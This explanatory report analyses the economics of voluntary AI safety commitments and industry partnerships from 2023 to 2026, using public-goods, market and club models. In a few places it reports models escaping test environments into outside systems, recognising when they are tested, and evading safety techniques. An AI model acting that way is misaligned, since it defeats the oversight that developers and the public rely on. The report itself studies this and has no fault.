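# Why AI companies and startups adopt safety practices voluntarily through industry partnerships, and what limits them

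## What companies have promised, and through which partnerships

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have jointly promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, warn one another of threats and, most recently, keep the ability to shut a model down. No law required them to sign these commitments. Safety work takes money and time, so a company that does it may fall behind one that doesn't. Why would a company do this work when its rivals may not, and does it help if they all promise to do it?

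A *voluntary commitment* is a public safety promise that no law requires a company to make. In July 2023, for example, seven companies promised the White House that outside experts would help them attack their new models to find faults, a practice known as red-teaming. An *industry partnership* is a lasting arrangement in which competing firms share safety information, set standards or make joint promises, with or without government. One example is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the same month. A *safety framework* is a single company's written policy on which model capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds a dangerous one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is an early example. An *alignment practice* is any training, testing or monitoring that aims to make a model behave as its developers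 intend, such as watching during training for attempts to break into computers without being asked to.

The four terms describe stages of one process. Companies make a promise through a partnership, each company writes it into its own framework, and engineers then have to change how they work on a model. A promise can fail at any stage.

### Why a firm might leave safety to others

Suppose ten households share a private road that ices over in winter. Gritting it takes one household an hour, which that household values at £4, and a gritted road is worth £2 to each of the ten. The hour therefore yields £20 of benefit for £4 of effort, but the household that does the work gets only £2 of the benefit and ends up £2 worse off. If every household avoids the work for this reason, the road stays icy. If they take turns over ten icy mornings, each household puts in £4 of effort and gets £20 of benefit.

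Economists call the £18 that goes to the neighbours an *externality*, an effect of somebody's choice on people who had no part in it. Smoke from a chimney is a harmful externality. The gritted road is a *public good* because the household that grits it cannot keep the neighbours off it, and one driver's use leaves just as much road for the next. *Free riding* means driving on the gritted road without ever taking a turn at gritting it. The problem arises whenever an action costs one party *c* and brings a benefit *b* to each of *n* parties, with *b* < *c* < *nb*, because the group gains from the action but the party that takes it loses.

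Much AI safety work follows this pattern. A developer that delays a release to check whether its model would help someone make a pathogen bears all the losses from the delay, while most of the people the check protects are strangers. Rivals also benefit, since a disaster with one company's model would probably bring suspicion on all of them. The developer keeps part of the benefit, because customers and courts also care whether its model is safe, so *b* may be larger than it looks. But a developer may also have more reason to skip the work than the neighbour does, because a neighbour who stays in bed gains only an hour, while a rival that skips its tests may also take the careful firm's customers.

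A company that has joined others in promising to follow a safety practice still saves money by skipping it, unless the other members notice and can penalize it. So the important facts about any partnership are who has joined, what exactly they promised and who checks that they do it.

### Four kinds of partnership

Promises to governments get the most attention. A government gathers the largest developers, usually with some smaller ones, and they sign a text about testing, security and disclosure. The companies mostly check their own compliance and report on themselves. The government doesn't always write the text. Citing reports in Semafor and Politico, Stan (2026) writes in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg drafted the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang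 gathered support for it among the other guests.

Forums run by companies admit only developers, and their members answer only to one another. The main one is the Frontier Model Forum, which its founders set up to identify good safety practice and make standardised evaluations possible. Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that it appeared five days after the first White House commitments, without three of the seven companies that had made them (Amazon, Meta and Inflection). Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

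Some partnerships also include civil society groups. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and its members now include universities, charities and media organisations. It publishes voluntary guidance on topics such as how to release large models safely. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academic researchers, builds shared tests. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, grades chatbots on how often they give unsafe answers across twelve kinds of hazard. The grade is an outside measurement of the finished chatbot, but it reveals little about how the company trained it or what the company does with models it has not released.

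Finally, a developer can promise one outside tester, either a government institute or a private evaluator, access to a model so that the tester can check it, often before release. The weak point is that the developer controls the access. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before deployment. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access.

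The kinds overlap. The 2023 promises to the White House include setting up or joining a forum, and the 2026 accord includes a promise to engage an outside auditor.

| Date | Commitment | Companies | Core promise | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July and September 2023 | White House commitments | July: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI. September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | Red-teaming, security, public reports | Nobody outside |
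| July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Founders: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Shared safety practice | The members |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | 16 at first, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu.ai | A published safety framework with risk thresholds | Nobody in particular; companies report publicly |
| September 2026 | White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls and audits | Board committee and external auditor |
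| November 2026 | Paris Call | Nine or ten, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI | Disclosure, shutdown mechanisms, incident reports | Independent evaluators "where appropriate" |
| December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | Participants from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others | Ten general principles | Nobody |

### From red-teaming to risk thresholds

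The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* contains eight promises. Companies promise to red-team their models, using both internal and external testers, for risks that include help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, and models' ability to copy themselves. They will share information on dangerous capabilities with each other and with governments. They will restrict access to unreleased model weights, the numbers produced by training, which let anyone who has them run the model. They will pay outsiders to report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish a report on each significant new model. The last two promises, to prioritise research on societal risks and to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, are so general that it is hard to imagine a company breaking them.

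The promises cover less than the list suggests, because those that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful than the signing company's own best at the time. Everything already on sale was exempt. Ee and O'Brien quote a different line from the July announcement, "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The choice of wording affects which companies' new models are covered. A company well behind the leaders could improve its models for years without reaching the industry frontier, but its next release would pass its own previous best.

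Ee and O'Brien also list gaps in the companies' commitments. The companies did not agree on when it is acceptable to publish a model's weights for anyone to download, a point on which Meta and most of the others differed. They promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, but apparently not text. They also did not explain how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model, so a company could find a serious danger, describe it in its public report and release the model anyway without breaking its commitments.

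The Seoul commitments of May 2024 partly close that last gap. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the full text. Each company promises to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds in it at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. It must also explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches them. In the extreme case, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This promise is much stronger than anything in the 2023 text, and any outsider can verify whether a company has published its framework on time.

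But each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. It may withhold details that would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. It need only explain how, "if at all", governments, academics or the public take part in outside scrutiny. The sixteen original signatories included organisations outside the United States, such as Mistral AI in France, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai, the only Chinese company. The British government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

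### The promises of late 2026

Three more texts followed within about ten weeks in 2026, after several developers had disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, which commits six companies to four layers of internal and external control. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, as Stan notes, but their companies did not sign.

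The Paris Call of 9 November is longer, and its commitments vary more in strength. In the version that appears as the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. Taken literally, that would be the strongest commitment in any of these texts. The passage addressed to developers alone is weaker. They promise to disclose capabilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, which a company could read as permission to carry on as before. Their firmest commitment, which has no equivalent in the Seoul text, is to have mechanisms for shutting down any model operation within their control, including during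 training and internal use. On sharing information about serious incidents, the signatories only "recognize the value" of better reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

The published lists of signatories differ. The Dutch government's list has nine states, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. The Canadian government's list, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), has six states, the same nine companies plus Sakana AI, and four civil society organisations. It is still open to new signatories, which may explain why it has fewer states, but not why Sakana AI is missing from the Dutch list. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the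 discussions. Amazon, Nvidia and xAI are on neither list.

It is unclear whether anyone signed the Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December. King Charles III invited AI leaders to his Scottish estate in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private talks on international affairs, developed the text with them in confidence. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) reproduces the ten principles as headings, which include "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable". Under the principles, AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and humans should remain accountable where the stakes are highest. The text beneath the headings includes some more specific points, such as a right to appeal to a human over the most consequential decisions in health,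 justice, education and security.

LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, follows the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories to the Dumfries House Principles. In *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the Ditchley Foundation, which drafted the principles, refers only to "participants" who contributed. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that the document has no list of signatories, so Ditchley's wording is the safer guide. Ditchley names six companies "and other major technology companies", with Meta and xAI not among the six, and says it does not intend to prescribe a regulatory system. The principles endorse safety practices but do not assign responsibility for carrying them out.

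Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear in every row of the table. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the White House Accord, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, and neither text has a Chinese signatory. A company that signed both therefore made promises that some of its largest competitors did not, so it has reason to worry about free riding.

### Voluntary in law, and voluntary under threat

All of these promises are legally voluntary, but companies may not have felt free to decline. Suppose the local council warns the ten households that if it finds the road icy again, it will send its own lorry and charge each of them £10 for ten mornings. Taking turns to grit the road themselves would cost each household £4 over the same period, so the threat makes the rota the cheaper option. Firms that expect regulation have a similar reason to promise something milder first. But the threat doesn't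 end free riding, because each household would still prefer the other nine to do the gritting, since a road that is clear on most mornings may be enough to keep the lorry away.

The threat of regulation is explicit in the 2023 commitments. The companies intended them to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", and the text describes them as a step towards a legal regime for generative AI. Ee and O'Brien considered it an open question whether the promises would provide a basis for regulation or hinder it.

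In September 2026 the source of the pressure on developers was less clear. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump opposed federal legislation, called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the developers' "self-policing". So the developers made their promise to a government that was not threatening to legislate. But state legislatures were passing their own AI rules, lawsuits against developers were multiplying, and the Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. The threat was more open in Britain. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that, days before the Dumfries launch, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee he wanted a global agreement on AI ready for world leaders to ratify in November 2027.

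A promise can also become stricter after companies make it, without any new law. In early December 2026, the White House's AI task force and the developers agreed on deadlines for putting the Accord's controls in place, the last of them on 31 January 2027. LaCasse describes the deadlines as binding, but adds that nobody yet knows what will happen to a company that misses one.

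## What a firm earns from safety: customers, investors and staff

Some safety work earns back its cost. A travel agency whose chatbot invents a refund policy faces angry customers and may have to honour the refunds, so it has reason to train the chatbot better even if other agencies don't. A company that profits from being careful will keep its safety promises even if no one enforces them. Whether companies keep such promises therefore depends largely on who pays when an AI system goes wrong, and on whether customers, investors and employees can tell a careful company from a careless one.

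### Safety as a way to cut costs

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses a market in which no law or partnership requires any safety work. One company, the provider, trains an AI model, and several competing firms, such as travel agencies, build it into their products. All of them try to maximise their own profit, and they act in four stages:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
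2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each firm decides how much extra safety training to do on its own version.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and prices adjust until customers buy all of it.

Safety matters to a firm because accidents add to the cost of serving each customer:

$$c = a + \frac{b}{n^{\beta}}$$

*n* is the amount of safety training behind the product, and *a* is the cost that would remain if that training were perfect. Accidents add further costs, such as fines and lost reputation. These equal *b* at the starting level of *n* = 1, and *β* sets how fast they shrink with more training. (The letters are Tsoy's, and *b* no longer means the benefit of gritting a road.) Suppose *a* is 0.32, *b* is 0.08 and *β* is 1, so the firm's cost starts at 0.40. Doubling the training cuts the cost to 0.36, but doubling the training again cuts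 it only to 0.34.

A firm with lower costs can charge less and sell more, partly at its rivals' expense. With *m* firms, firm *i* sells

$$q_i = \frac{2-\gamma-(2+\gamma(m-2))\,c_i+\gamma\sum_{j\neq i}c_j}{(2-\gamma)(2+\gamma(m-1))}$$

where *γ* measures how readily customers will switch between the firms' products, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. A firm's profit, before it pays for its safety work, is the square of its output multiplied by the size of the market.

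For two firms with *γ* = 0.5 and a market of size 1, where no customer would pay more than 1, the formula reduces to (1.5 − 2*c*₁ + 0.5*c*₂) / 3.75. If both firms have costs of 0.40, including the provider's fee, each sells 0.24 and earns 0.24², or 0.0576. Safety work cuts a firm's cost, again including the fee, to 0.36.

| Who does the safety work | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
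| Neither | 0.0576 | 0.0576 | 0.1152 |
| Firm A only | 0.0683 | 0.0551 | 0.1234 |
| Both | 0.0655 | 0.0655 | 0.1311 |

Firm A gains 0.0107 by doing the work alone, but firm B loses 0.0025, so their combined gain is only 0.0082. If both do it, each gains only 0.0079, because competition makes them pass much of the saving on to customers through lower prices.

Suppose the work costs each firm 0.009. If B doesn't do it, A should, because A would gain 0.0107. If B does, A still should, because the work would raise A's profit before that cost from 0.0551 to 0.0655, a gain of 0.0104. The same is true for B, so both firms do the work and each ends up with 0.0565, slightly less than if neither had done it. They do more than is good for their joint profit because part of each firm's gain is the other's loss, whereas the households on the icy road did too little because most of the benefit went to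 their neighbours.

Customers gain 0.0119 because the price falls from 0.64 to about 0.62, while the two firms together lose 0.0021. If the firms could agree to skip the safety work, they would be better off, but their customers would lose more than the firms gained. An agreement between rivals about safety can therefore reduce the amount of safety work they do, at least when that work saves a firm money.

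Tsoy shows that the result holds for any number of similar firms. For small changes in cost, a firm's own profit responds more strongly to its safety work than the industry's total profit does, by a factor of (2 + *γ*(*m* − 2)) / (2 − *γ*). With *γ* = 0.5, the factor is 4/3 for two firms and 4 for ten. However, Tsoy also finds that each firm's target level of safety falls as the number of firms rises, because each firm sells less and so has less money to save by preventing accidents.

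### Why the provider may do too little

The provider's safety training, by contrast, improves every firm's product at once. Suppose ten travel agencies use its model, and better training would save each of them £1 million. If the training costs £6 million, the industry gains £4 million overall. But the provider earns money only through its fees. If bargaining gives it half of each agency's saving, it collects £5 million and loses £1 million. The agencies would be willing to pay it another £2 million between them, but each one negotiates alone, after the provider has decided whether to fund the training.

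In Tsoy's formulas, a provider that charges flat subscriptions and captures half of the savings may do as little as a quarter of the safety training that would maximise the industry's profit. This assumes that the firms still do some training of their own, and that the provider's data loses value quickly when a firm applies it to a particular business (Tsoy's transfer parameter *ρ* is 0.5). However, firms competing fiercely for customers value safety more and will pay higher fees for it, which gives the provider a reason to do more training. Tsoy therefore concludes only that the provider *may* invest too little.

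This analysis is theoretical, and it leaves out much of what the joint commitments cover. Tsoy considers only lower-impact errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, which become steadily rarer with more training. The analysis depends on a company's costs rising with the harm it causes, and this doesn't hold for catastrophic risks. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $1 billion. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk.

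In the base case, the provider also suffers no loss of reputation when its model misbehaves, and nobody can hold it liable. This is more realistic for a supplier whose name customers never see than for a frontier developer with its own chatbot. In an appendix, Tsoy considers a liable provider and finds that moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider passes the cost back to the firms. A frontier developer's reputation probably gives it more reason to be careful than the base case allows. But Tsoy also assumes that safety training never makes a product less useful or delays its release, and delay is the drawback that worries companies in a race.

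### Buyers who cannot see what they are buying

Customers in Tsoy's market respond to prices rather than to safety itself, and developers profit from safety because it prevents expensive accidents. In practice, a hospital or a bank might pay extra for a model it believed was safer. That would give developers another reason to invest in safety, but only if buyers could tell which models were safer.

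Suppose a carefully built system costs £12 to supply and is worth £20 to a buyer, while a careless one costs £6 and is worth £8. If buyers can't tell them apart and half of the systems on sale are careful, a buyer will pay the average value, £14. A careful seller then makes £2 per sale and a careless one £8. If only a quarter are careful, buyers will pay no more than £11, and the careful sellers lose money and leave. Buyers are then left with careless systems at £8, even though the careful ones would have created more value for everyone. Economists call this a *market for lemons*, after the American slang for a bad used car.

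*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how 330 people behaved in such a market. In each of 30 rounds, a participant judged a loan application, a hotel review or a picture of a skin lesion, or handed the task to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons only 15%. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw a label for systems that had done well in accuracy tests. All the good systems had the label, but so did a third of the lemons, since a system trained on poor data can still do well in a test.

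Participants used even this imperfect label to avoid lemons, and the benefit was large enough to make up for a doubling of the number of lemons in the market. The label helped less when nine of the ten systems were lemons, because it was then usually wrong. With three lemons, one passes the test along with seven good systems, so seven of the eight labelled systems are good. With nine lemons, three pass along with the one good system, so only one of the four labelled systems is good. Even participants who could identify the one good system with certainty handed over only about 58% of the decisions.

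Erlei and colleagues tested accuracy and data quality, which are easier for a buyer to judge than safety. Their participants learned after every round whether the answer was right. A company that buys a model may use it for years without learning whether it would help a stranger make a weapon, and might never find out if it did. The harm also falls mostly on other people, so even a buyer with perfect information might not pay much to avoid it.

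Unlike the used-car seller, who knows which cars are bad, a developer may not know how safe its own model is. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often recognise that they are being tested. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic tells prospective shareholders its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". A developer that can't measure its model's safety with confidence will struggle to charge a premium for it.

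Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A buyer can use these frameworks to compare what the companies plan to do, but not to tell which companies are careful, because a careless company can easily copy a good plan. The buyer therefore needs a check by somebody who doesn't profit from the sale. A large customer may not consider a small supplier that lacks a certificate from such a check.

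### What business customers ask for

Business customers have more power than participants in an experiment because they can send a developer a questionnaire, demand an audit or write conditions into a contract. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises companies that buy AI to negotiate notice when promised protections materially change, a right to have problems fixed and, where feasible, a way out of the contract. Sharma sits on an international committee for AI standards, and the suggestions are sensible, but they aren't evidence of how many buyers insist on such terms or whether a developer that refuses them loses sales.

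Most of the available evidence on how business customers choose AI models concerns price and performance. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, who called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating". He added that some open models are as good and cost less. According to data cited in the same article from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time in April 2026. The data don't show why customers chose Anthropic. It is the developer most closely associated with safety, but its models also had a strong reputation for programming.

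*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which was slow by the company's standards. Mowshowitz blames the models' practical quality relative to competitors', and mentions concerns about how long Anthropic keeps data from users of its Fable model. His account differs from the view that customers chose Anthropic for safety, because those customers should have stayed when a rival's product improved. A buyer's lawyers can check in a contract how long the supplier keeps data, and turn the deal down if they object, but they can't tell from the contract whether the model would deceive its user.

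The US government punished Anthropic for limiting how its models could be used, the clearest case of a large customer reacting to a developer's limits. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Nolan, in February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War (the Pentagon) designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warns investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra contractual protection.

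A government that wants weapons is an unusual customer, and some private buyers may have admired the refusal, though nobody seems to have measured this. Still, the case shows that a developer can't assume the market will reward restraint, because one of the world's largest buyers may want less of it.

### What investors reward

Investors own part of the company, so they ought to care about accidents that could destroy it. They also want growth, and delaying a release slows it, at least in the short run. Both concerns appeared in one document as part of Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public.

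Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus US law requires before a company first sells shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. The founders' company will hold 50.1% of the voting power on most other shareholder votes. These arrangements give investors who buy shares little say over how the company earns its profits.

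This protects cautious managers from shareholders who want faster releases, but it gives no more power to shareholders who want caution. Sharma points out that outside investors can sue to enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10% of a defined group of voting shares for a year and keep that stake throughout the case. Under Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and one other officer normally make the final judgement on whether the company has assessed a model's risks adequately. Sharma suggests that, before approving a launch, boards budget for a 90-day delay to find out whether the company could afford to use its own safeguards.

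Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. The section on risks runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic also lists its concern for safety as a business risk, warning that this stance may bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

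The length of these warnings is a poor measure of how much investors value safety. Companies can face legal claims if they mislead shareholders about a risk, so their lawyers have every reason to list as many as they can. Mowshowitz, who read the document closely, had the impression that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If that is right, the company's advisers presumably thought such willingness would put buyers off. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) similarly suggested that the public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the shares. Still, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October, according to Mowshowitz. Its public commitment to safety did not keep investors away, although they may have invested for the growth and tolerated the commitment.

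OpenAI has offered only a statement from its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he said the company would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". He evidently expects public shareholders to make such decisions harder. At the same time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who may also want a quick return.

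*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared news and database records of AI incidents with what the publicly traded companies involved had told shareholders. It matched 1,901 incidents to annual or quarterly reports from both before and after the event. In half of these cases, the company mentioned that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next report. Disclosure depended heavily on who was harmed. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes.

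Two incidents at Alphabet, Google's parent company, illustrate the difference. In November 2024, its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet's reports covered that type of risk both before and after. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, and neither report mentioned any risk of that type. This is roughly what one would expect from Tsoy's cost formula. Investors hear about a harm if it is likely to cost the company money, and a company that faces no such cost has little to gain from preventing the harm. The share of incidents missed depends on how finely one sorts the risks, but 26% remained uncovered even when Allmendinger and colleagues counted any mention of any AI harm as a match.

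A company that warns investors about a risk is not necessarily doing anything about it. The share of S&P 500 companies that name AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, but their exposure probably did not grow sixfold. Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier research on cybersecurity in which companies' warnings were associated with later breaches, until the regulator issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to include warnings whether or not they were particularly exposed. They also cite a study by Jiang and colleagues, who found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had disclosed the risk. Investors do respond to incidents, but a company can apparently weaken that response with a paragraph of text, which is much cheaper than preventing the incident. Disclosing more specific information may do more to improve safety. Injuries at American mines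 fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial reports.

In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) tested whether investors demand a higher return for holding shares that are sensitive to news about AI risk. Shen sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 by type of risk and measured how strongly each company's shares moved with each type of news. There was a reliable effect only for news about misinformation, and not for news about privacy and security, malicious use, or social and environmental harm. The shares most sensitive to misinformation news returned about half a percentage point more per month than the least sensitive, after adjustment for the usual factors.

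Even the one positive result, in the misinformation category, probably reflects news about policy rather than misinformation. The category's largest peaks came from policy news, including the EU's AI Act, American executive orders and technology companies' voluntary safety commitments, so Shen interprets the result as a reward for bearing uncertainty about regulation. If so, joint promises might help share prices by making future policy easier to predict, but companies that hadn't signed would benefit equally. The articles did not yield a usable measure of news about AI systems' own safety and failures, so the study can't show whether investors care about the kind of risk that most concerns frontier developers.

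### What employees can see

Few people can train a frontier model, and some of them worry about what they are building. If those who worry prefer to work for a careful company, it can hire them more easily or pay them less. Suppose 2,000 researchers would each accept $50,000 a year less for that reason. The company would save $100 million a year, which is a large sum for a safety team but only a little over half a day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The larger gain would come from hiring a few exceptional people who would otherwise have joined a competitor, but that is much harder to estimate.

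The argument that safety practices help a company attract and keep staff rests mostly on what companies and their employees say about themselves. Data on job moves can't settle it, because a researcher may change employer for the pay, the computing power or the chance to work with a former colleague. A proper test would compare similar job offers from companies with different safety records, or check whether resignations rise after a company weakens its safety framework.

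Unlike customers and investors, employees can see how the company works. They know how long the tests in the public report took and whether anybody read the results. This could make them good judges of whether the company keeps its safety promises, and a company that expects its best people to leave if it breaks a promise has a reason to keep it. But employees who see a problem can't always stop it. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to break into outside systems.

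Employees may also have mixed feelings about a delay, because many own shares and a postponed release can cost them money, as it can other investors. Anthropic plans to give its staff a special class of stock with votes on limited matters but no right to profits. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That power may or may not make the company more careful, depending on what employees want when caution becomes expensive.

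## What a firm gains by joining others: evidence from older industries

An AI developer can test its models, publish a safety framework and hire careful staff without joining a partnership. A partnership therefore has to offer something more, such as protection from other firms' mistakes, cheaper research, a say in the rules or benefits that only members receive. Other industries have run such partnerships for decades, and researchers have measured whether their members became safer.

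### What a company can't get alone

Suppose an accident at one of six AI developers would cost each of the six $3 billion, because governments would restrict them all and worried customers would put off buying. A developer can spend $400 million on safety to lower the chance of an accident at its own laboratory by five percentage points. That saves it only $150 million on average, so it won't spend the money. But the same work also saves the other five a total of $750 million on average. If all six spend the $400 million, each saves an average of $900 million.

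The chemical industry learned in the 1980s how much one company's accident can harm the others. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite polls in which favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Except within a few miles of a plant, people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little to protect its own reputation. Nash found that American trade associations had imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government saw as untrustworthy, inherently unsafe or lacking self-control.

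Companies that work together can also share the cost of research. A test for a dangerous capability costs about the same to develop whether one company uses it or six, so if it costs $30 million, six companies could pay $5 million each. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that AI developers do too little safety research partly because the costs come early and rivals share in the results. King and Lenox suggest that a firm as big as Du Pont could even gain by teaching weaker chemical companies what it knows, since it has so much to lose from their accidents.

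Members also help write the rules and can argue for requirements they already meet. Firms that dislike somebody else's rules can found a rival programme. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013), a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, describes one such case. Environmental groups set up the Forest Stewardship Council to certify well-managed forests, and the American paper industry responded with its own certificate. The environmental groups condemned it, and were still not satisfied after the industry made its standards stricter.

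### The theory of clubs

The remaining gain is the *club benefit*, which only members receive. Economists call it a *club good*, which is like a public good except that the supplier can keep people out. A half-empty cinema and a safety label are both examples. Any number of members can display the label, but the programme can forbid outsiders to do so.

In Potoski and Prakash's theory, a voluntary programme is a club that mainly requires its members to do useful work, such as cutting pollution. Everyone benefits from the cleaner air, but only members get the label, which may win them customers or friendlier treatment from neighbours and regulators. A company could advertise its good work without a club, but it could also drop its own policy at any time. A joint programme's rules are harder to change, and people are more likely to recognise a label that many companies use.

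Suppose some safety work costs a firm £100,000 a year and saves it £60,000 in accidents. The firm won't do the work for the savings alone. If the work also comes with a club's label worth another £50,000, the firm joins the club and ends up £10,000 ahead. Let *c* be the cost of the work, *s* the saving and *v* the value of the label. The club changes the behaviour of firms for which *s* < *c* < *s* + *v*. Firms for which *s* is greater than *c* would have done the work anyway.

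Any firm that would do the work only because of the label would gain more by cheating, that is, by taking the label without doing the work. The firm in the example gains £10,000 if it does the work, but £50,000 if it cheats. To deter cheating, the average penalty must be more than *c* − *s*, which is £40,000 here. If the club catches only one cheat in four, the penalty for those it catches must exceed £160,000, including the loss of the label.

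A club can therefore fail in two ways. Weak firms may join because they have the most to hide, which economists call *adverse selection*. Or members may sign and then not do the work, which is *moral hazard*. Potoski and Prakash list outside audits, publication of each member's results, and sanctions as remedies.

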